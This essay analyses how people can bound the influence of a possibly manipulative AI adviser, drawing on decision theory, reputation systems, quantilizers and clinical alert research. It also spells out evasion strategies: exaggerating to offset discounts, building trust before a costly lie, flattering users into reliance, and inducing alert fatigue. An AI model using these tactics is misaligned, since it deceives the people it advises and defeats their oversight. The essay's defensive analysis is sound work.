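An adviser can also produce extreme recommendations without malfunctioning, by comparing many options and reporting the one that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose an AI compares three equally profitable products, and its profit estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be too high by 0.85 on average, because the AI tends to pick whichever product it overestimated most.

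The effect shrinks when the options really differ. If the true values are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the AI picks the best product 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, the disappointment is only 0.07. (The original article gave 0.22 and 0.00 for these cases, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.)

The highest estimate tends to be more inflated when there are more options. With 30 equally good products, it is too high by about 2 standard deviations of the estimation error on average, and with 1,000 it is too high by about 3.2. A human buyer might compare three plans for the season, while an AI can easily compare thousands. If their estimates are equally noisy, the forecast for the AI's top choice will be more inflated on average.

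That doesn't necessarily make it the wrong choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in a 2026 blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, that the problem is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, shrinking them by the same fraction toward the same average leaves their order unchanged. But the inflated number matters when the retailer decides how many units to buy, or whether the new product is worth buying at all. *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues that the right correction depends on whether you want to choose the best option or estimate how good it is.

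Shrinking estimates toward the right prior removes the bias. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in online experiments at Meta. In a simulation of 10,000 experiments, the raw estimates from those with statistically significant results were too high on average, but estimates shrunk toward the correct prior were not. A properly shrunk estimate already accounts for the chance that a high number is partly luck, so it needs no further correction when somebody picks it for being high. However, Mudd and colleagues warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to a wrong prior after this kind of selection.

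Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage than inflating the estimate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers options whose score is their true value plus an independent error. If the error has very light tails, such as those of a normal distribution, and true value has no upper limit, selecting options with ever higher scores also raises their average true value without limit. With heavy-tailed error, high scores can come almost entirely from mistakes. The paper is mainly about training an AI model to earn high scores from an imperfect scoring system, and it proves that if the scoring errors are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than before training. For the retailer, having the AI search through more plans could make the top recommendation worse.

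### Karnofsky's case against extreme estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made a similar argument about charities in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was responding to people who chose charities using rough calculations of how much good each dollar would do. Some reduced their estimates to 10% or 20% of their original value to be cautious, but he thought such reductions could be far too small for a very uncertain estimate.

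Karnofsky points to a beer-rating website as a model. The site gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at its average score of 3.66. A beer with three real five-star reviews gets (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 ≈ 3.97, while one with 100 five-star reviews gets 4.88. The choice of ten is a judgment call. Karnofsky believed the site had once used a higher number, and that lowering it had dramatically changed the rankings.

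He then considers a claim so rough that its likely error is as large as the claim itself. Suppose the prior for an action's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody claims a value of X with an error of standard deviation X. The formula for two normal distributions gives an adjusted value of

X × 1/(1 + X²) = X/(X² + 1).

After adjustment, a claimed value of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1, and 100 becomes about 0.01. Karnofsky uses this to answer *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens an enormous harm. Under the formula, a bigger threat is a weaker reason to pay, whereas simple expected-value reasoning seems to require paying because a big enough threat outweighs any small probability.

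But this depends entirely on his assumption that the error grows in proportion to the claim. That assumption is reasonable for a number somebody made up, but much less reasonable for an AI forecast based on a storm warning or a signed contract, where a large number may be just as accurate as a small one.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised another objection in the comments on GiveWell's post. He agreed with adjusting estimates toward a prior, but argued that the prior is not always normal or log-normal (meaning that the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed). Some health programs save nearly as much money as they cost, or more, so the good they do per dollar of net cost has no upper limit. If the prior has a heavy tail, some extreme claims deserve belief.

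### Limiting any one line of argument

Karnofsky's second argument, in the GiveWell essay that recommends capping uncertain arguments, distinguishes two kinds of reasoning behind an estimate. In *sequence thinking*, a person combines their best guesses into a single chain of reasoning and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In *cluster thinking*, they consider a decision from several perspectives and limit the influence of the uncertain ones.

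One of his examples is an argument by the economist Robin Hanson for having one's body frozen after death. It depends on ten propositions, each of which Hanson considers 50% to 80% likely. Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of success between 0.1% and 11%. But if just one proposition really has a probability of 1 in 100,000, or the argument omits an unlikely condition, that estimate is far too high. An AI's plan with ten plausible steps has the same weakness.

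Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who has reasoned that they should jump from a height. They could try to allow for being drunk, but they would decide how much to allow with the same impaired judgment. An absolute limit on unusual actions doesn't depend on that judgment. Someone whom an AI has skillfully persuaded is in a similar position, because the AI may also have influenced their sense of how much to discount its advice.

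Probability theory only partly supports discounting extreme recommendations. Karnofsky's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) treats each perspective as an estimate with its own uncertainty. In the simplest version, with normal distributions, more uncertain estimates get less weight. This weighting shrinks a claim's influence without capping it, so a large enough claim can still dominate the result. Limiting that influence requires a further assumption, such as uncertainty that grows with the size of the claim or heavy-tailed errors.

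Karnofsky's detailed example uses very heavy-tailed distributions, and he reports medians because the means came out unrealistically high. That is a significant caveat for anyone who wants to choose the action with the highest expected value, because an expected value is a mean.

### Ignoring arguments one cannot evaluate

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a stronger kind of resistance in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. Reading other unorthodox historians finally changed his mind. Their theories were equally convincing but contradicted one another, so he concluded that he could not judge arguments in this field. He decided to accept the views of professional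 archaeologists and ignore even good arguments against them.

Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response. If false claims come with arguments as convincing as those for true ones, a convincing argument multiplies the odds by 1 and should not change anybody's mind. AI advisers can come close to meeting this condition. In the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, for example, the chatbot persuaded many people to choose whichever fund it was told to promote. A buyer could test an adviser by asking a fresh copy to argue for the opposite order. If both arguments are equally convincing, the buyer learns that the quality of the argument doesn't indicate which order is better.

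However, a recommendation can be informative even if the argument for it is not. If an adviser has been right on about 80% of similar forecasts, its recommendation deserves some weight, however good or bad its explanation sounds. Alexander's reasoning supports disregarding how persuasive the adviser is, but it justifies ignoring the recommendation only if there is no other reason to trust the adviser.

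### Protecting old mistakes

Rules that favor the normal view also preserve its mistakes. A law student cited *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization, in a comment on Alexander's essay. The student found that nearly everyone involved had convincing legal and scientific arguments for it, and only one justice dissented. Someone who deferred to respected experts at the time could easily have supported sterilization.

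Karnofsky warns in GiveWell's essay that favoring normality can encourage people to conform to terrible beliefs. He admits that he initially resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including how much more a donation can achieve in poor countries than in rich ones. He had underestimated how much research was behind them. Alexander says that people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

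A business may not notice that it is rejecting good advice. Suppose demand has jumped to 400 units, but the retailer dismisses the adviser's recommendation as a malfunction and orders 100. It can't sell more than 100, so its sales records will appear to confirm the baseline. If it uses those records to judge the adviser, each correct recommendation will count as a mistake, and the adviser will have less influence next time. To avoid this, the retailer has to estimate the sales it missed, for instance from how early in the week it sold out.

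Karnofsky argues that a surprising claim should gain influence by becoming less uncertain, and that a lack of obvious flaws is not enough. Independent confirmation can reduce the uncertainty very quickly. In the malfunction example, one recommendation of 160 should move the order by less than 1 unit. If a second adviser of the same kind also recommends 160, the best shift is about 7 units, and if a third does too, it is about 40, because three malfunctions that happen to agree are less likely than a real surge in demand. This assumes that the advisers fail independently, which different AI models often don't.

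## What can a cap guarantee against an adviser that adapts to it?

An adviser that knows how a retailer discounts its advice can choose recommendations that offset the discount. For example, if the retailer shrinks each recommendation to a quarter of its distance from a baseline of 100 units, the adviser can get an order of 400 by recommending 1,300. A cap of 20 units above the baseline prevents this, but it limits only a single order, and the adviser will make another recommendation the following week.

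### Exaggeration

If b is the baseline order, r is the order the adviser wants and w is the weight given to its advice, the adviser can obtain r by recommending b + (r − b)/w. With a baseline of 100 and a target of 400, cutting the weight from one quarter to one eighth only raises the required recommendation from 1,300 to 2,500. Shrinking advice toward the baseline therefore gives no protection, at any weight above zero, against an adviser that knows the weight and can recommend any number.

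A second opinion doesn't help much if the adviser can predict it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* works out the adviser's best recommendation when the client may also consult a rival AI. Suppose the retailer gives the adviser's recommendation a weight of one quarter when it consults only the adviser, and gives each recommendation a weight of one fifth when it also consults the rival. The rival recommends 100 units. If the retailer always consults the rival, the adviser can recommend 1,600 and still get the order of 400 it wants. If the retailer consults the rival at random half the time, no single recommendation produces an order of 400 in both cases. The adviser's best choice is then about 1,417, which leads to an order of 429 without the rival and 363 with it. Both orders miss the adviser's target slightly, but they are still far too large for the retailer.

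Penalizing exaggeration works better. In the same model, the penalty can grow with the square of the distance between the recommendation and some benchmark. A retailer could create such a penalty by comparing each recommended number with actual sales and paying the vendor less for large misses. Suppose real demand is 100, and the penalty per squared unit of exaggeration is one sixteenth of the adviser's loss per squared unit between the order and the adviser's target. The adviser then recommends 700 instead of 1,300, and the order is 250. This halves the damage, but a 20-unit cap would have limited the order to 120.

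An adviser with good intentions may also exaggerate. If demand is about to reach 400 and the adviser knows the retailer will move only a quarter of the way toward its recommendation, it has to recommend 1,300. In the paper's forecasting experiment, people made more accurate final forecasts, on average, when the company's AI adjusted its advice to offset the errors of a personal AI.

### What if the retailer sees through it?

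A retailer that knows its adviser exaggerates can correct for it, but the adviser can then exaggerate more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when both sides understand each other's motives, this escalation ends with the adviser's message revealing only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 400 units. The adviser knows the figure and always wants the retailer to order 30 units more than that. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the order and the amount it wants. The most informative outcome has only two messages. The adviser says "low" if demand is below 190, and the retailer orders 145, or "high" if demand is above 190, and the retailer orders 295. When demand is exactly 190, the adviser wants an order of 220, and both orders are 75 units away from that, so it has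 no preference between the messages. An adviser that wanted 75 or more extra units could not credibly tell the retailer anything about demand.

The retailer can do better by committing in advance to order whatever the adviser recommends, up to a ceiling of 370 units. The adviser then no longer needs to exaggerate beyond the 30 extra units it wants. The retailer's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 28 units under this rule, compared with 53 when it tries to interpret the two messages and 87 when it has no advice.

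The retailer's promise to follow recommendations up to the ceiling has to be binding. A retailer that receives a recommendation of 220 can work out that demand is 190 and will be tempted to order that amount instead. An adviser that expects this will start exaggerating again. Software can enforce this rule more reliably than a buyer can. Following the adviser without any ceiling would give a typical error of 30, so most of the benefit here comes from following an adviser whose bias is small. If the adviser wanted 150 extra units, the best ceiling would be 250, which is the order the retailer would place without advice.

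If stated confidence is discounted, a manipulator will state lower confidence, and the discount will penalize only an honest adviser that reports its real 99%. Penalizing unusual advice can also keep an honest adviser from giving it. If one surprising forecast would lose the retailer's trust, the adviser may make safe forecasts until its reputation is strong enough to risk a strange one.

### Small shifts add up

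A cap measured from last week's order slows a manipulator without stopping it. Tightening the cap from 20% to 5% only delays the week in which the order passes 400 units from the eighth to the 29th, and a 1% cap delays it to the 140th. But a 1% cap is weak if software revises the order every hour, since 140 hours is less than six days. (Repeated small commands from flight-control software played a part in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.)

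One remedy is to measure the cap from a baseline that the adviser cannot influence. If the retailer recalculates the baseline each week without using orders the adviser has shaped, and it stays at 100 units, a 20% cap limits each weekly order to 120. A manipulative adviser can still add 20 unwanted units every week, or 1,040 a year.

The retailer can limit that too, with a *cumulative budget*. If the adviser may shift orders by a total of 200 units a year, it can waste at most 200 units. But good advice also uses up the budget. An adviser that correctly adds 20 units in each of the first ten weeks would have no influence for the other 42 weeks.

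### Letting advisers earn influence

A better budget shrinks only when an adviser does harm, and grows when the adviser is useful. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a method that does this, the *Influence Limiter*. It was designed for websites that use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like. Sellers have a reason to post fake ratings on such sites, often under many names.

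Whenever somebody rates an item, the system records how much the rating changes its prediction for the user. If the user later rates the same item, the system checks whether that change made the prediction better or worse. It then limits the rater's influence on the next item so that any harm they do cannot exceed the good they have already done plus a small starting allowance.

A retailer could use the same idea with money. Suppose each unit ordered above the baseline earns $1 if it sells and loses $1 if it doesn't, and the adviser starts with $20 of credit. Each week, the retailer lets the adviser add only as many units as its credit could cover if none of them sold. The adviser recommends ordering 400 units every week, and for the first four weeks demand is 400.

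| Week | Credit before the order | Order | Gain from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 120 | $20 |
| 2 | $40 | 140 | $40 |
| 3 | $80 | 180 | $80 |
| 4 | $160 | 260 | $160 |
| 5 | $320 | 400 | depends on demand |

By the fifth week, the adviser has enough credit for the retailer to follow it fully. If it was building trust in order to lie, it can now cause a loss of $300. That loss would cancel the $300 the retailer earned from its earlier advice, and the adviser's credit would fall back to $20. The retailer can never end up more than $20 worse off than if it had ignored the adviser from the start, however the adviser times its lies.

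The small early orders also let the retailer test the advice. If it orders 120 units and sells them all, it gets some evidence that the adviser was right, which it would not get by rejecting the advice.

Resnick and Sami call a system *(n, c)-robust* if an attacker with up to n fake identities can do at most c immediate damage in total. The Influence Limiter achieves this, under mild assumptions about the attack, by giving each identity an allowance of c/n. The guarantee holds whatever share of the raters is honest, whereas a median fails once half its sources are bad. A rater that wants as much influence as possible also does best by rating honestly.

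### Why some good advice has to be lost

In the example, the retailer earned $300 from the advice in the first four weeks but could have earned $1,200 by following it fully, so the protection cost it $900. If the allowance were $10 instead of $20, the adviser would need one more week to earn full influence, and the retailer would miss about $290 more. Each further halving would add roughly the same cost.

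Resnick and Sami prove that the Influence Limiter discards at most on the order of log(n/c) of the information from each genuine rater, measured over all the items that rater ever rates. This bound grows slowly. Halving the allowance c adds only a fixed amount, and protecting against 10,000 fake identities instead of 100, with c at 1, only doubles it. The loss also stops once a genuine adviser eventually earns full influence, whereas a fixed cap discards some of the adviser's best advice forever.

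They also proved that no (n, c)-robust method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. The proof uses attackers that guess at random. Suppose an attacker sets up 1,000 fake advisers, and each flips a coin every week to predict whether demand will rise or fall. About 31 will get the first five weeks right, and one will probably get the first ten right. Its record will then look the same as a knowledgeable adviser's. A retailer that must limit the damage from lucky guessers therefore also has to limit the influence of knowledgeable newcomers until their records are longer than luck could easily produce. With a million fake advisers, one will probably be right for about 20 weeks instead of ten, so newcomers must be limited for longer.

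If the number of identities is unlimited, no track record is long enough, so a robust system would have to ignore everyone. A retailer should therefore attach the credit to something hard to replace, such as a verified vendor, so that an adviser that has used up its credit can't get more by returning under a new name.

How a system combines its sources also affects how much a manipulator can achieve with fake identities. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) found that common "nearest neighbor" methods, which rely on the users most similar to the customer, can be highly vulnerable, while methods whose predictions are linear, or become linear as data accumulate, are relatively robust.

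The Influence Limiter counts only the immediate harm from a rating, and Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker could use one rating to distort later predictions. In the purchasing example, an adviser might persuade the retailer to hold a clearance sale. The sale could make a small profit, which would raise the adviser's credit, but also fill the sales records with unusually high numbers. The retailer's baseline would then be too high for months. The credit system would count none of the damage from the resulting orders, because the adviser didn't recommend them.

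### Trust saved up for a large decision

A manipulator can choose which decision to spoil. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. An enemy has a reason to behave like a friend for a while, because a reputation for good advice makes a later lie more effective. The model describes when the enemy gains more by using that reputation to deceive than by preserving it.

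Suppose an enemy adviser gains whatever the retailer loses, and one lie will end the relationship. Lying about this week's order would gain the adviser $1,000. Telling the truth would cost it $1,000 but give it a 90% chance to lie about a $50,000 order next month, so waiting is worth 0.9 × $50,000 − $1,000 = $44,000. The adviser does better to be honest this week, and the retailer learns nothing from its honesty. If the retailer starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the adviser is an enemy, and an enemy would be honest about small orders, that chance is still 10% after 49 honest recommendations.

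Raising the stakes gradually from small decisions will expose an impatient hostile adviser, but a patient one can wait until the stakes are high. The retailer is also at risk near the end of a contract, when the adviser has little future influence to lose.

Measuring trust in money helps because it accounts for the size of an adviser's errors. Suppose an adviser makes 49 good recommendations worth $1,000 each and then one that loses $100,000. It has been right 98% of the time but has cost the retailer $51,000 overall. Under the Influence Limiter, with a $20 allowance, the last recommendation could have lost at most $49,020, leaving the retailer no more than $20 worse off overall. But the Influence Limiter limits only the overall loss, so a trusted adviser can still lose everything it has earned for the retailer at once. A retailer that would go bankrupt after losing $49,000 in one week therefore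 also needs a cap on each order.

### Pooling experience between customers

An adviser with many customers can betray each of them once, so the customers have good reason to share their experiences, but some of them may lie. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) presents a protocol that protects honest members of a community even if most of the others are manipulators.

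His main example is a game of favors. In each round, two people meet at random, and Alice can give up 1 unit to do Bob a favor. The favor brings Bob either a large benefit or nothing, and on average it is worth slightly more than 1 unit to him. If Bob reports that he received nothing, the others cannot tell whether the favor happened to bring no benefit, Alice never did it, or Bob is lying.

The protocol gives every pair of people a probability of interacting, which starts at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm makes small changes that bring some groups together and separate others. The protocol also keeps a digital currency balance for each person to track who owes favors to whom. In Christiano's simpler designs, manipulators could hoard the currency until honest people ran out and had to stop helping one another. He solved this by counting changes in the logarithm of each balance.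 Each unit then becomes more valuable as a balance falls, so the balance never reaches zero and the protocol never has to block honest people for lack of funds.

Let k be the number of rounds divided by the number of people, and let ρ be the most one person can gain or lose in a single interaction. Christiano proves that the honest group's loss per dishonest person is at most on the order of ρk^(2/3), compared with what the group would have earned by dealing only with its own members. If k grows eightfold, this bound only quadruples. He also proves that no protocol can guarantee a loss below the order of ρk^(1/2), because honest people need some bad experiences to identify the manipulators.

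This limit is weaker than the Influence Limiter's because the possible damage keeps growing, although more slowly than the number of interactions. But it allows for groups with different tastes and for people who report their experiences falsely. The theorem also covers customers choosing among products or services, so a group of honest retailers choosing among AI advisers would do nearly as well as if they had known from the beginning which ones were worth using.

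The bound is proportional to ρ, so capping how much each decision can lose strengthens it. Raising the most that one order can lose from $1,000 to $50,000 makes the guarantee 50 times weaker. Christiano's protocol also requires verified identities, and it decides only whether to accept a proposed interaction, not which of several good advisers is best. He notes that even honest people might sometimes gain by departing from the protocol.

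### When reliance grows with use

The methods so far assume that the retailer controls how much influence the adviser has. A person who uses an AI every day may gradually stop checking it. Oberman models this with a number ε, the share of the person's decisions that follow the advice. The rest of the time, the person does what they would have done anyway. After each message, ε changes to

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

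where η measures how much the message builds reliance and δ measures how quickly reliance fades.

A safety check at launch gives little protection in this model. Suppose the check rejects any message that would shift the person's behavior by more than their current level of reliance allows. Every message passes, because a person who follows 5% of the advice cannot be shifted by more than 5%. Every message still passes next month, when they follow 30%. The limit rises with the person's reliance, just as a cap measured from last week's order rises as the orders grow.

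Oberman also considers a ceiling on ε that the adviser cannot raise. This is a limit on how often the person follows the advice, whereas the retailer's cap limits how far each recommendation moves an order. Let γ be the discount factor, meaning that a benefit in the next round counts γ times as much as the same benefit now. If each round is worth at most 1, the person's whole future is worth at most 1/(1 − γ). A ceiling of ε then limits the loss in the value that the person can guarantee for themselves to

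ε/(1 − γ)².

The bound contains a square because the adviser can divert the person in any round, and each diversion can spoil the whole remaining future. With γ = 0.9, the future is worth at most 10, and a 5% ceiling limits the loss to 5. With γ = 0.95, the future is worth at most 20, and the same ceiling allows the person to lose all 20. The bound is informative only if the ceiling ε is less than 1 − γ, so people who care about the distant future need a very low ceiling.

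A ceiling also cannot undo damage already done. In one of Oberman's examples, a person can move from a good state to a bad one but not back, as when a retailer signs an exclusive contract it cannot cancel. If the adviser keeps pushing for the contract and has a 5% chance of succeeding each week, the retailer has about a 93% chance of signing within a year (1 − 0.95⁵²), even if the ceiling holds every week.

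### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Limiting reliance doesn't remove the adviser's motive to build it. Oberman assumes the adviser's reward is the user's approval, and that users who rely on the adviser more also approve of it more. In each round, the adviser can either answer as helpfully as possible or send a slightly less helpful message, such as flattery, that builds reliance.

In his main numerical example, flattery costs 0.1 of approval now. If reliance starts at zero, the first flattering message raises it to 0.01, and this adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade during the session, and γ is 0.95. In a session of 15 rounds, flattery in the first round has 14 later rounds in which to pay off:

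0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097.

That is less than 0.1, so the adviser does best by never flattering the user. A 16-round session adds another term, which raises the total to about 0.102 and makes flattery worthwhile.

If the session never ends, the adviser does best by flattering the user for the first 64 rounds, until the user follows about 47% of its advice. Capping that share at 5% would make further flattery useless once the user reached the cap, but the adviser would still have a reason to flatter the user up to that point. Wiping the adviser's memory and resetting the user's reliance to zero every 15 rounds would remove that reason.

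The right session length depends on how well flattery works. If each flattering message closed 10% of the remaining gap to full reliance instead of 1%, flattery would benefit the adviser even in a session of three rounds. Over 15 rounds, it could raise reliance from zero to 77%. Frequent resets therefore don't guarantee a limit on influence, and a ceiling doesn't remove the incentive to build influence, so Oberman concludes that neither can replace the other. A ceiling also limits helpful influence, and a reset erases useful memory. A company can erase a chatbot's memory much more easily than a user's habit of trusting it.

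Oberman's numbers illustrate how the incentive works and are not estimates for real products. The model also leaves out a common response to advice, using the information in it to make a different plan. A buyer advised to order 400 might ask what the adviser has noticed instead of ordering 400 or ignoring the advice. The model doesn't include the loss of skill from disuse either, and neither a ceiling nor a reset would restore a buyer's ability to forecast sales alone.

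### Choosing at random among ordinary actions

A cap only works on something measured as a number, but many decisions, such as choosing a supplier, have no natural measure of distance. A *quantilizer* instead uses probability to limit how unusual a decision can be. Jessica Taylor proposed the method while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. The system ranks the actions that people ordinarily take by how good they appear, then picks one at random from the best fraction q.

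Suppose the retailer lists 100 suppliers that its buyers would ordinarily be equally likely to choose. Unknown to the retailer, one of them is a fraud that would cost it $10,000. A random choice from the whole list has an expected loss of $100. If the retailer lets an AI adviser rank the suppliers and then chooses at random from the top ten, a manipulator can put the fraud in the top ten, but it then has only a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, so the expected loss is at most $1,000. If the retailer takes the adviser's first choice, the loss can be $10,000.

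In general, choosing at random from the best fraction q of the list makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as usual, so it multiplies expected harm by at most 1/q. The retailer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. No other method with the same limit on harm does better by the adviser's ranking. But the guarantee requires an independent random choice and a list that the adviser has not influenced. The method also never selects an action that nobody would ordinarily take, even if that action is by far the best.

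The guarantee is also useless when ordinary actions already carry large risks. Suppose half of the 100 suppliers would unexpectedly earn the retailer $10,000 and the other half would lose it $10,000. The buyers' random choices break even on average, but a manipulator can fill the top ten with suppliers that lose money. Counting only the losses, an ordinary choice has an expected harm of $5,000. The guarantee limits the expected harm of choosing from the top tenth to ten times that, or $50,000, which is more than the $10,000 the retailer could lose on any supplier.

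Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves a more general version of this point. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when there is a limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests. If an action can be better or worse than its score suggests by any amount, only imitating the ordinary choices has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, using a score that only partly matched the real goal. They did better on the real goal than systems trained to maximize the score, which learned to exploit it. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one game and did somewhat worse in the other two, including the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The programs learned from a limited number of games played by humans, so they only approximated real quantilizers.

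Quantilizers also have trouble with repeated decisions. If q is one tenth, the method can make a particular pair of choices 100 times as likely as usual, and a particular series of eight choices 100 million times as likely. The total harm is still at most ten times the usual amount if the harm from each choice adds up separately, but this limit doesn't hold if the harm comes from the combination. For example, eight large orders in a row could fill the retailer's warehouse and leave no room for fresh stock, although each order would be ordinary by itself. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that a computer can find the resulting policy efficiently, but it assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. A manipulator that spreads one harmful plan over many ordinary steps would violate that assumption.

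## What has medicine learned from clinicians who override machine advice?

In hospitals, the check on a machine's advice is usually a clinician, who can *override* a warning or recommendation by acting against it. Researchers have studied overrides for about 20 years, and more recently they have tested how clinicians respond to AI advice that is deliberately wrong. Clinicians dismiss nearly all of some kinds of machine advice, whether or not it is important, but other kinds lead them to make mistakes they would have avoided on their own.

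### Alert fatigue

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software can check the order against the patient's allergies, test results and other drugs, and alert the doctor to problems. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, distinguish passive alerts, which need no response, from interruptive alerts, which do. An interruptive alert can be a *soft stop*, which the doctor can weigh and click away, or a *hard stop*, which blocks the order unless a second person lifts it.

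Doctors override most soft stops. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues put the override rate for drug safety alerts at 49% to 96%. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) cite a recent review that found a range of 44% to 97% for drug-allergy alerts. At their own hospital in Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that the software produced in 2023.

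Many of these overrides were probably appropriate. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned a drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could potentially drop 52% to 70% of the alerts safely, assuming these patients had tolerated the drug.

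But the prescribers barely distinguished between serious and trivial alerts. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. They most often selected the reason "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but physicians at the hospital said colleagues often see an alert coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. This is *alert fatigue*, in which people who see frequent false alarms learn to dismiss all alerts, including important ones. Masud and colleagues cite earlier research that linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold higher risk of harm from a drug.

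Dismissing every alert can look like good judgment when most alerts are false. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about 88% of the time. Individual doctors could hardly have worked out that figure, because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

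Alerts can still improve prescribing when doctors dismiss most of them. Of the 69 studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed, 58 reported an improvement. Randomized trials reported one less often (8 of 13) than non-randomized studies (50 of 56), and most of the studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria, so the real benefit is probably less consistent than the total suggests.

Alert fatigue is also a risk for any company that sends unusual AI recommendations to a person for review. If a retailer's software sends its buyer 50 recommendations a week and 49 turn out to be fine, the buyer will probably start approving them unread. A manipulative AI adviser could cause this on purpose by making odd but harmless recommendations until the buyer stops checking them.

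### A hard stop that delayed treatment

One answer to alert fatigue is to make important alerts impossible to dismiss. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomized trial of this idea that they and their colleagues published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin.

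The researchers divided nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals into two groups. Clinicians in the first group who ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The block was nearly a hard stop, but clinicians could get around it by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the second group, pharmacists phoned clinicians about the risk, as they had done before the trial.

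The block changed prescribing far more than the phone calls did. Clinicians dropped the order, meaning they did not repeat it within 10 minutes, after 57.2% of the 194 blocks. In the comparison group, they dropped 13.5% of the 148 orders that would have triggered a block. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, so people may get used to hard stops too.

The ethics board overseeing the trial was at first so confident in the alert that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from half the clinicians. About six months later, the board ended the trial early to protect patients whose clinicians had the alert. One patient had received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, had not received it as a preventive treatment. A third patient had received warfarin one day late, and a fourth had received it three days late.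 The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, reported that none of the four patients was harmed.

Four is a substantial number, because only 52 patients in that group had orders that triggered the alert. The trial did not establish how much bleeding the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar write that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom recommends using hard stops "extremely judiciously", where no alternative exists. His example is prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

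The trial also shows that escalation can fail even when the rule allows urgent exceptions. Clinicians could get a necessary order through with a phone call, yet some patients still waited for days. A retailer that holds large orders for a second signature runs the same risk. If the adviser is right about a surge in demand and the signature takes days, the delay can cost as much as rejecting the advice.

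### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

The alerts above warn about something a doctor has already decided to do. AI systems can also recommend a treatment, as the retailer's adviser recommends an order. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested how doctors respond to such recommendations when some are dangerous (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025).

Researchers put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward in London, with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation on a screen and chose again. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and each doctor saw four safe ones and two unsafe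 ones. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses of one or both treatments.

The researchers also asked whether the doctors would stop the machine if it were about to give the recommended treatment automatically. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. (The 92% in the paper's abstract also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion.)

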